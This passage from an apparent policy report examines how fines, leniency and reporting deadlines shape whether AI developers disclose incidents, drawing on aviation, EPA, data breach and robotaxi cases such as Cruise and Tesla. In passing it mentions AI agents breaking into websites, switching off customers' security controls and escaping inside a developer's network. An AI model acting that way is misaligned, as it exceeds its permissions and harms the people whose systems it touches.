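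The penalty discount for self-reporting should depend on what the authority already knows. If the authority has almost no evidence, an offender is unlikely to be caught and needs a large discount to come forward, but a small one is enough if the evidence is already good. A developer that admits its agents broke into a website before anyone has identified them should therefore get a larger discount than one that admits it after a journalist asks about it.

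Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why offenders may still stay silent:

- The discount may be too small.
- They may underestimate the penalty or the chance of being caught.
- They may know that their own case is unusually hard to detect.
- They may not realise that they have broken a rule.

Very large fines for concealment may encourage developers to monitor less, because a developer cannot knowingly conceal an incident it never noticed. The law should therefore either impose a separate duty to monitor or treat a developer as knowing what a reasonable search would have found, as the FDA does with device makers.

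Deterrence theory has other limits. Nobody knows *p* for AI incidents, and managers' estimates may differ greatly from officials'. Shareholders bear the fine, while the person who decides to hide an incident may be protecting a bonus or a launch date. A fine large enough to offset a tiny chance of discovery could be far out of proportion to the harm, or more than a small company can pay.

### When reporting pays

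Kaplow and Shavell's basic model leaves out the cost of publicity, which may be larger for an AI developer than any fine. Let *C* be the cost of disclosure, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Let *F* be the fine after self-reporting and *G* the fine after concealment. If exposure later costs the same as disclosure now, reporting is cheaper when:

*C* + *F* < *p*(*C* + *G*)

The fine for concealment, *G*, must therefore exceed (*C* + *F*)/*p* − *C*. Suppose disclosure costs $5 million (*C*) and a developer that reports pays no fine (*F* = 0). If the chance of discovery, *p*, is 20%, *G* must exceed $5 million ÷ 0.2 − $5 million, or $20 million. If the chance is 50%, *G* must exceed only $5 million.

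| Chance that silence is discovered | Fine needed if disclosure costs $5 million | Fine needed if disclosure costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than $45 million | More than $450 million |
| 20% | More than $20 million | More than $200 million |
| 50% | More than $5 million | More than $50 million |
| 80% | More than $1.25 million | More than $12.5 million |

Better detection reduces the fine needed to deter violations. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% cuts the necessary fine by almost nine-tenths. Whistleblower protection and audits can therefore replace much of a large penalty.

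Confidentiality can encourage reporting even more. Suppose a confidential report costs the developer $1 million, mostly for lawyers and staff time, while public exposure would cost $5 million. At a 20% chance of discovery, staying silent has an expected cost of $1 million before any fine, so even a small fine for concealment would make reporting cheaper. This is a good argument for California's exemption of incident reports from public records requests, but the exemption works only if the developer trusts the state to keep the report confidential.

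Exposure may also cost a developer more than voluntary disclosure because customers resent a cover-up. If disclosure would cost $5 million and exposure $15 million, the fine needed to deter concealment at a 20% chance of discovery is $10 million, down from $20 million if both would cost $5 million.

### Maximum fines under the AI laws

The last column of this table assumes that disclosure costs 5 million dollars or euros, that a developer pays no fine if it reports, and that it expects the maximum fine if the authority discovers that it did not report.

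| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 83% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 83%, then 63% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 25% for a fine of €15 million; 1.6% for a company with €10 billion in turnover |
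| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Not applicable, because the Act has no duty to report each incident |
| US FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order | 14% after 30 days of silence |

California's maximum fine is too low to make a developer report an incident unless the developer thinks discovery is very likely. The maximum was $10 million until shortly before the law passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. At that level, reporting would have made financial sense whenever the chance of discovery was above 33%.

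The state might find several violations in one cover-up, such as a missing report, a false statement and a breach of the company's own safety framework. It would need 20 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to reach $20 million. The penalty must reflect the violation's severity, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains, so the state cannot assume it will get the maximum each time.

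Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but California's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). New York's list of violations has the same limit, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. With no fine for concealment, the inequality becomes *C* < *pC*, which can never be true. A small developer that thinks only about money will therefore stay silent unless exposure would cost it more than disclosure. Both legislatures should extend the penalty for missing reports to every company that has to report.

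New York has a smaller daily penalty of $1,000, but only for large developers that fail to file or correct a statement of who owns them and where they operate. It does not apply to late incident reports.

Article 101 is far stronger, since a company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million. If the chance of discovery were 20%, the Commission could fine such a company almost €56 million for the underlying breach, and the company would still be better off for having reported. In California, even a full waiver would be too little to make reporting worthwhile unless discovery were very likely.

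South Korea's fine applies to companies that ignore an order to stop or correct a breach, among other violations. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A $20,000 fine would hardly affect a large developer, so the pressure to comply must come from the order itself and the publicity around it.

The FRONTIER bill's penalty accumulates daily, so with a 20% chance of discovery, staying silent for more than 20 days is more expensive than reporting promptly. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could sue for this penalty, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. For wilful breaches of an emergency order, the U.S. House bill adds criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison.

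But a daily penalty can also discourage a developer that has already missed the deadline from reporting at all. Suppose it has hidden an incident for 30 days. If it reports now, it faces $5 million in disclosure costs and up to $30 million in fines. If it stays silent and has a 20% chance of being discovered on day 60, its expected cost is 0.2 × ($5 million + $60 million), or $13 million, so it would do better to keep hiding the incident. To avoid this, the government should promise a steep discount to late reporters who come forward voluntarily. In this example, any fine below $8 million would make reporting cheaper than staying silent.

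### How leniency has worked in aviation

Since 2015 the FAA has handled most mistakes by airlines, pilots and mechanics under what it now calls its Compliance Program. Inspectors can respond to a violation with advice, training or improved procedures, without formally finding that anyone broke the law. The programme is meant for problems such as flawed procedures, simple mistakes, misunderstandings and fading skills.

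The FAA's programme excludes intentional and reckless violations, and cases in which a company or person will not complete the agreed correction. Repeated violations can also lead to legal enforcement. These exclusions closely match responsive regulation, but there is little evidence that the programme improves safety. GAO reported in 2020 that the FAA had not evaluated whether the programme worked and that no single office was responsible for overseeing it.

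The FAA also has an older programme for companies that disclose their own violations. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation immediately and adopts a lasting fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to disclose that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It told the FAA that it had stopped flying them, but it kept flying some, and the FAA supervisor overseeing Southwest's maintenance knew. The aircraft made more than 1,400 further flights before the airline had inspected them all. Inspectors later found cracks in several of them.

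Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement to Congress, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general blamed the supervisor's overly close relationship with the airline. The FAA then sought $10.2 million, and Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million. The rule was sound, since it required the airline to stop immediately, but nobody independent checked that it had. An AI authority should have a second official, who does not work with the developer every day, confirm that the developer has met the conditions for leniency.

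### The EPA's audit policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the most thoroughly studied leniency policy for companies, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000. The EPA waives the part of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the violation if a company finds the violation through regular audits or a similar system, reports it within 21 days and meets the other conditions. If the company meets every condition except having such a system, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The EPA can still take away any money the company saved by breaking the law, so that honest competitors do not lose out.

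The company must also:

- discover and disclose the violation before the government or someone else would probably have found it
- correct it, normally within 60 days
- take steps to prevent it from happening again
- cooperate with the agency

The policy excludes repeated violations, violations that caused serious harm or an imminent danger, and breaches of an earlier order or agreement.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if their state gave immunity for disclosed violations. Leniency and the threat of enforcement therefore both encouraged disclosure.

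Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that the facilities that had disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less, and the results suggest that this trust was generally deserved. But facilities choose whether to disclose, and a manager who is already improving a plant may be more willing to disclose violations. The improvement may therefore reflect which facilities chose to disclose as much as any effect of the policy.

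Another of their studies, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), is less encouraging because it found that companies with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep promises to police themselves. Companies were more likely to keep such promises when regulators inspected heavily but had not explicitly threatened the company with a penalty. An AI authority could therefore keep inspecting developers that have reported an incident, while making clear that the inspections are routine.

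Companies may also use leniency mainly for small violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically more minor, and many concerned paperwork. A developer might similarly report a string of trivial errors to build a reputation for openness while hiding a serious loss of control, so the number of reports a company files is poor evidence of its honesty.

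### Fines for late data breach reports

European privacy regulators have already fined companies that reported late. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for late notice of the breach described earlier and for poor records of it. The notice was about two days late, counting from 3 January 2019, when Twitter should have known about the breach. The commission had proposed a smaller fine, but regulators in other countries objected, and the EU's data protection board told it to raise the amount.

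The Dutch authority fined Booking.com €475,000 around the same time. Criminals had tricked hotel staff in the United Arab Emirates into giving up their passwords, then accessed the data of more than 4,000 customers. Booking.com learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, 22 days late.

The fines are almost equal, although one company's delay was about 11 times as long as the other's. Regulators consider other factors too, but a developer would struggle to predict its own fine from these cases. Publishing separate fine ranges for delays of a few days, a few weeks and longer would give it a reason to report on day 4 instead of day 25.

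Both fines were also tiny compared with the legal maximum. Twitter paid less than 1% of the roughly $60 million it could have faced. Such a small fine is defensible for a company that came forward and was two days late. But if developers expect similarly small fines for hiding an incident, the high maximum in the AI Act loses most of its effect. At 1% of a €300 million maximum, the fine would be €3 million. If disclosure cost €5 million, the chance of discovery needed to make reporting cheaper than hiding the incident would rise from 1.6% to 63%.

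Uber's case shows how much more a company can pay when it conceals a breach. In 2016 hackers took data about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet, and did not tell the public until November 2017. It later paid $148 million to settle claims by US states. A jury also convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime, and he received probation. Uber's breach was much larger than the other two and fell under different laws, so concealment alone does not explain the difference in payments. The case also shows that the person who organised a cover-up can be prosecuted while the company pays a civil settlement.

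Personal penalties should apply only to people who knowingly hide an incident or lie about it, for the reasons behind aviation's "just culture".

### Grounds for immediate escalation

Normally an authority should begin with correction. The following grounds justify skipping the early steps.

| Ground | What the authority should have to show | Case for escalation | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
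| Concealment | Someone responsible for reporting knew of the incident and chose silence, or staff destroyed evidence | Silence must cost more than reporting, or companies will choose it | A confused company can look like a dishonest one |
| False statement | The developer knew that a statement was false, had no reasonable basis for it, or failed to correct it | The authority depends on the developer for most of its facts | First reports often contain honest mistakes, and fear of a fine makes them vaguer |
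| Repetition | The same kind of failure happened after the developer knew its cause | Advice has already failed | Developers that monitor well find more repeated failures |
| Refusal to remedy | The developer missed an agreed date without a good reason | Further talks would reward delay | The repair may be technically impossible, or the developer may honestly dispute it |
| Continuing danger | People remain at serious risk from the system | A warning may come too late | Danger alone does not prove that anyone behaved badly |

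Concealment will usually be the hardest to prove. At Twitter, some staff knew of the problem while the people responsible for reporting it did not. That was a failure of organisation, so a moderate fine and a corrective plan were suitable. If the company's lawyers had known and told staff to stop investigating, a far larger fine would have been justified. Investigators can often tell concealment from poor organisation by checking the dates and recipients of internal messages.

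Before SB 53 passed, California legislators narrowed the second ground by exempting false or misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exemption is sensible for a first notice, but not for an error that the developer later finds and leaves uncorrected. Cruise paid penalties for its incomplete account of the robotaxi crash.

Incidents should count as repeated only when they have the same cause. A developer with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a thousand, even if its product is safer. Two unrelated failures may be bad luck, but a second failure from a fault the developer had promised to fix is strong evidence that persuasion did not work.

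Continuing danger should always lead quickly to an order, but it justifies a fine only if the developer knew of the danger and kept the system running. Southwest met that test. Continuing danger would not justify fining a developer that discovered a fault this morning and is still working out how to switch the system off.

### Grounds for leniency

| Ground | Condition | Case for leniency | Case against |
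|---|---|---|---|
| Early report | The developer came forward before the authority, a victim or the press had identified it | The authority might never have learned of the incident | Reporting is already a legal duty |
| Good detection | The developer's own monitoring found the incident | Punishing discovery discourages companies from looking | Outsiders can't easily judge how good the monitoring is |
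| Full cooperation | The developer preserved evidence and handed over unfavourable records without delay | It saves time when the danger is greatest | Companies with expensive lawyers are better at seeming cooperative |
| Prompt repair | The developer limited the harm and warned the people affected | Victims benefit immediately | The developer may have had to do this anyway |
| Honest mistake | A competent developer could have made the same error | A fine would not prevent the next one | In a new field, almost any error can seem understandable |

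A discount on the penalty for the underlying breach gives developers a reason to report early while detection is too weak to enforce the reporting duty easily. The objection to rewarding early reports is reasonable in principle, since nobody gets a discount for paying taxes on time, but the authority can shrink the discount as detection improves.

Leniency should never cancel a repair order, compensation for victims or the recovery of money that the developer saved by not complying. It should also end if the developer breaks the promises it made to get it. The EPA's policy includes similar conditions, which stop a company from confessing to a violation, accepting a reduced penalty and then continuing as before.

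An authority could turn these grounds into a published scale. Suppose the law allows fines of up to $30 million, and disclosure would cost $5 million for the hypothetical developer whose server-management agent switched off security controls at three customers. Reporting is then cheaper for the developer than staying silent only if the fine after reporting is below *p* × $35 million − $5 million.

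| When the developer reports | Estimated chance of discovery | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone outside the company has noticed | 20% | $2 million |
| After a customer has complained to the authority | 50% | $12.5 million |
| After the authority has obtained the customer's logs | 90% | $26.5 million |

These are upper limits, and an honest mistake might deserve no fine. The authority could only guess at the percentages, so it would do better to publish the three stages and a range of fines for each. A developer deciding whether to call the authority would then know that waiting for a customer to complain could cost it another $10 million.

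## Automated driving as a complete example

No AI authority has yet used a scale of fines like that, but regulators of automated cars have carried out almost every step of this procedure. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports and oversees recalls. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also issues the permits that driverless cars need.

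### The Standing General Order

On 29 June 2021 NHTSA served Standing General Order 2021-01 on 108 companies, including car makers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). Existing law lets the agency order anyone to file reports, so it did not need a new statute. It has amended the order three times since, and the list now has 106 names. A listed company knows the order binds it without having to work out whether it meets a threshold.

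The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A "Level 2" driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed but needs an attentive human driver.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a serious crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The company does not have to decide whether the system caused the crash. This removes the main excuse for delay, but it also means companies must report crashes that were entirely another driver's fault.

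The deadlines have become longer since 2021.

| Crash | Original order, 2021 | Just before the 2025 amendment | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user involved | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days; a pedestrian or cyclist counts only if struck |
| Airbag deployment only | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
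| Vehicle towed away only | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving systems; no report for Level 2 |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, but not for minor damage when another vehicle hits the automated one |

The clock starts when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice includes a news article, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call, whether or not the company has verified the claim. This clock is much harder for a company to delay than one that starts when the company makes a determination.

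NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a serious crash. The delay in follow-up is a good argument against very short deadlines for AI developers, unless the authority has staff ready to act on the reports.

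### Reporting a defect within five working days

Under a separate rule, 49 CFR 573.6, a manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect or do not comply with a federal safety standard must tell NHTSA within five working days, even if nobody has crashed. *49 C.F.R. Part 573* allows a short first report that identifies the manufacturer and the vehicles and describes the problem. The manufacturer can send other details, such as its repair plan, when it has them. The report is the first step of a recall, in which the manufacturer must also notify owners and fix the defect free of charge.

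Industry objected to the deadline from the start. In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days, according to the agency's reply (Carter, 1971, *FMVSR Interpretation*). The limit is still five working days.

A federal court ruled in 1983 that a manufacturer can't escape its duties by avoiding a decision about whether a defect exists. Even so, General Motors did not report a faulty ignition switch until 2014, about a decade after some of its engineers first saw the problem. It paid $35 million, then the maximum penalty for late reporting.

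The two duties work well together. NHTSA can use crash reports to question a manufacturer's silence about a defect, and the defect rule requires the manufacturer to act on what the reports show. Most of the AI laws impose only a reporting duty. The closest equivalent to the defect rule is Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems.

### Thousands of reports, but no mileage

In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems and 130 with automated driving systems. NHTSA now estimates that it will receive about 9,574 reports a year, including 445 updates, though it considers its figure for Level 2 systems somewhat high.

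| Type of report | Expected per year |
|---|---|
| Level 2, five-day reports | 3,704 |
| Automated driving systems, five-day reports | 2,810 |
| Automated driving systems, monthly reports | 2,615 |
| Updates | 445 |

NHTSA estimates that each report takes a company two hours, or about $250 at the agency's estimate of labour costs. An AI incident would usually take longer to describe, but these figures suggest that a factual first notice need not be a heavy burden to file.

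The data have serious faults, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists many of them. One crash can appear several times, because companies file updates and more than one company may report it. The 2025 amendment reduced the duplication by generally requiring only one company to report each crash. Some companies also mislabeled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

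Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so crash counts alone can make a company with a lower crash rate look worse. For example, if one company has 60 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 20 crashes in 2 million, the first has three times as many crashes, but its rate is 3 per million miles, compared with 10 for the second.

Good monitoring can also make a company look worse. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost at once, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. Tesla's large share of the Level 2 reports therefore partly reflects how much data its cars transmit. An AI developer that searches its logs thoroughly would also look worse if an authority published raw counts of reports.

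Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need all three to judge whether the system had failed. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, and stated that the public had never connected those four to Autopilot or to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questioned how much anyone could learn from such heavily redacted records. The reports show that a system was in use but do not prove that it caused the deaths.

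The public files also give only the month and year of each crash, so outsiders can spot a report that is several months late but can't check whether a report met the five-day deadline.

### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

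| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise meets NHTSA and the DMV, and files its one-day report with NHTSA. It does not mention the dragging. |
| About 10 days after the crash | Cruise files its second report, which also omits the dragging |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video, after hearing about the dragging from another agency |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
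| 26 October | Cruise stops driverless service across the country |
| November | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars |
| June 2024 | The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, imposes a $112,500 penalty |
| 30 September 2024 | Cruise agrees to a consent order with NHTSA and a $1.5 million penalty |
| 14 November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |
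| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business |

Cruise said it had played the whole video at the October meeting, but the DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's staff had planned to rely on the video to show what had happened and did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

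Cruise's own inquiry, conducted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards officials. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. A company's inquiry can criticise its culture frankly and still judge its motives more leniently than a prosecutor would.

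Each authority escalated because of a different fact.

| Authority | Fact that led it to act | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | The car was unsafe after the impact, and Cruise had left this out of its account | Immediate suspension |
| Public Utilities Commission | Cruise had kept the dragging from it for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Two compulsory reports omitted the dragging | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting |
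| Justice Department | Cruise filed a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000, and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution |

The recall dealt with the software, while the fines, totaling $2,112,500, were all for what Cruise had reported or left out, not for the crash itself. This fits the case for treating an honest report of a serious failure leniently and a misleading one severely. The fines were tiny for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did far more damage because it stopped the service and reduced public trust, although high costs and competition also contributed to the closure.

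The Cruise case weakens one of NHTSA's reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Cruise contacted the agency promptly but left out the most important fact, that the car had moved after the impact. The compulsory reports mattered because they gave prosecutors a written statement to compare with the video. The omission would have been even harder to excuse if the form had included a direct question about movement after the impact.

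As part of the penalty, the consent order also required Cruise to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it was operating and how far they travelled. NHTSA needed the same information from the other companies too.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. Most of the reports had a one-day or five-day deadline. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla sent many of them in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection that it said it had fixed.

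NHTSA's September letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), lists 123 suspect reports. For each one, the agency asked when Tesla had first received notice and why it had taken so long to report. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021 and a list of any reportable crashes that customers had described to Tesla but Tesla had not reported.

NHTSA sent a revised version in October and gave Tesla two more weeks to reply. Instead of that list, the agency asked how Tesla handled complaints that its own data did not support, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered. These are sensible questions, because a company has notice of a claim whether or not it believes it. If Tesla reported only crashes that its own data confirmed, it was making the same mistake as the monitor maker Aequitron.

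The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. If all 123 reports broke the order and belonged to one series, the total would reach that maximum after 41 days. California's frontier AI law has no daily penalty for late reports.

NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome. Electrek (2026) reported that in January 2026 Tesla was still answering questions in several investigations at once and called the volume "unduly burdensome". In one of the other investigations, Tesla said it had 8,313 records left to check by hand and could manage about 300 a day. An authority can slow its own inquiries by asking for too much at once, but a company with well-organized crash data would also have found the questions easier to answer.

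The penalty should depend on whether a data fault really hid the crashes or staff knew of them and waited to report them. If staff knew, the case would be much closer to Cruise's. To find out, the agency needs the dates in Tesla's internal records, which it has the power to demand.

### Waymo's recalls and freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared video also showed a Waymo car trying to pass police vehicles that were holding back freeway traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of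 Incidents*.

The restriction applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026)). It will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, although the DMV has no authority outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was Waymo's second freeway pause of the year.

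Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November. The DMV had suspended Cruise's whole driverless service, but a narrower order made sense for Waymo because the known danger arose on one type of road, and the DMV's stated reason was how the cars drove, not what the company had told officials.

Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The federal order covers only crashes, so it would not have required Waymo to report these events. The DMV acted on the near misses six days after the construction-site incident. It did so because they had happened in public and it could restrict a permit without waiting for an injury.

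By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of them before it had a fix, according to Carscoops. The five-day rule allows this because the deadline runs from finding the defect rather than from repairing it. A recall without a fix still puts the danger on record and starts regular progress reports. Until a fix is ready, a robotaxi company can also keep its own cars away from the dangerous conditions, whereas a manufacturer that has sold its cars can only warn their owners, unless it can change the software remotely.

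### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The definition of notice would transfer to AI almost unchanged. A developer's reporting deadline could run from when it receives a credible allegation from any source, including a journalist or the owner of a hacked website. The developer would then have to report the allegation before disputing it. In the case of the German wiki, the deadline would have run from the date OpenAI first heard of the agents' edits, and the company could not have waited to finish its research before reporting.

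A law could also adapt the 30-second rule to AI agents by requiring a report of any serious failure in a system that an agent had changed during the previous 24 hours. The report would be required whether or not the agent was known to have caused the failure, and the investigation would determine the cause. This would produce some irrelevant reports, as the crash order does. It would not work for harm that develops slowly, such as biased hiring or bad medical advice.

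An AI authority should ask developers for usage figures from the beginning. The best equivalent of mileage depends on the product. For a coding agent, it might be the number of tasks completed with permission to change live systems, and for a chatbot, the number of conversations about health. Developers already have such figures for billing or monitoring and could give them to the authority in confidence.

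A serious road crash leaves a wreck, an injured person and usually a police report, so people outside the company know that something happened. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and customers told NHTSA about Tesla crashes. But if an AI agent escapes inside its developer's network, there may be no outside witnesses, so an AI authority would depend more on auditors and employees to find unreported incidents.

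Cars are also easy to count and find. Each has an identification number and a registered owner, so NHTSA can ask what share of a recalled model the manufacturer has repaired. Nobody has a similar register of the copies of an open AI model, and businesses unknown to the developer may have built it into their products.

The largest difference is that NHTSA and the DMV had the legal power to act on what they learned. NHTSA had decades of experience with recalls, investigations and penalties before it asked for its first automated-driving report, and the DMV had issued the permits that it later suspended or restricted. California cannot order a remedy under its frontier AI law and has no permit to withdraw, so even after a frank report of a continuing danger, officials might be able to do little except warn people and ask the developer to stop.
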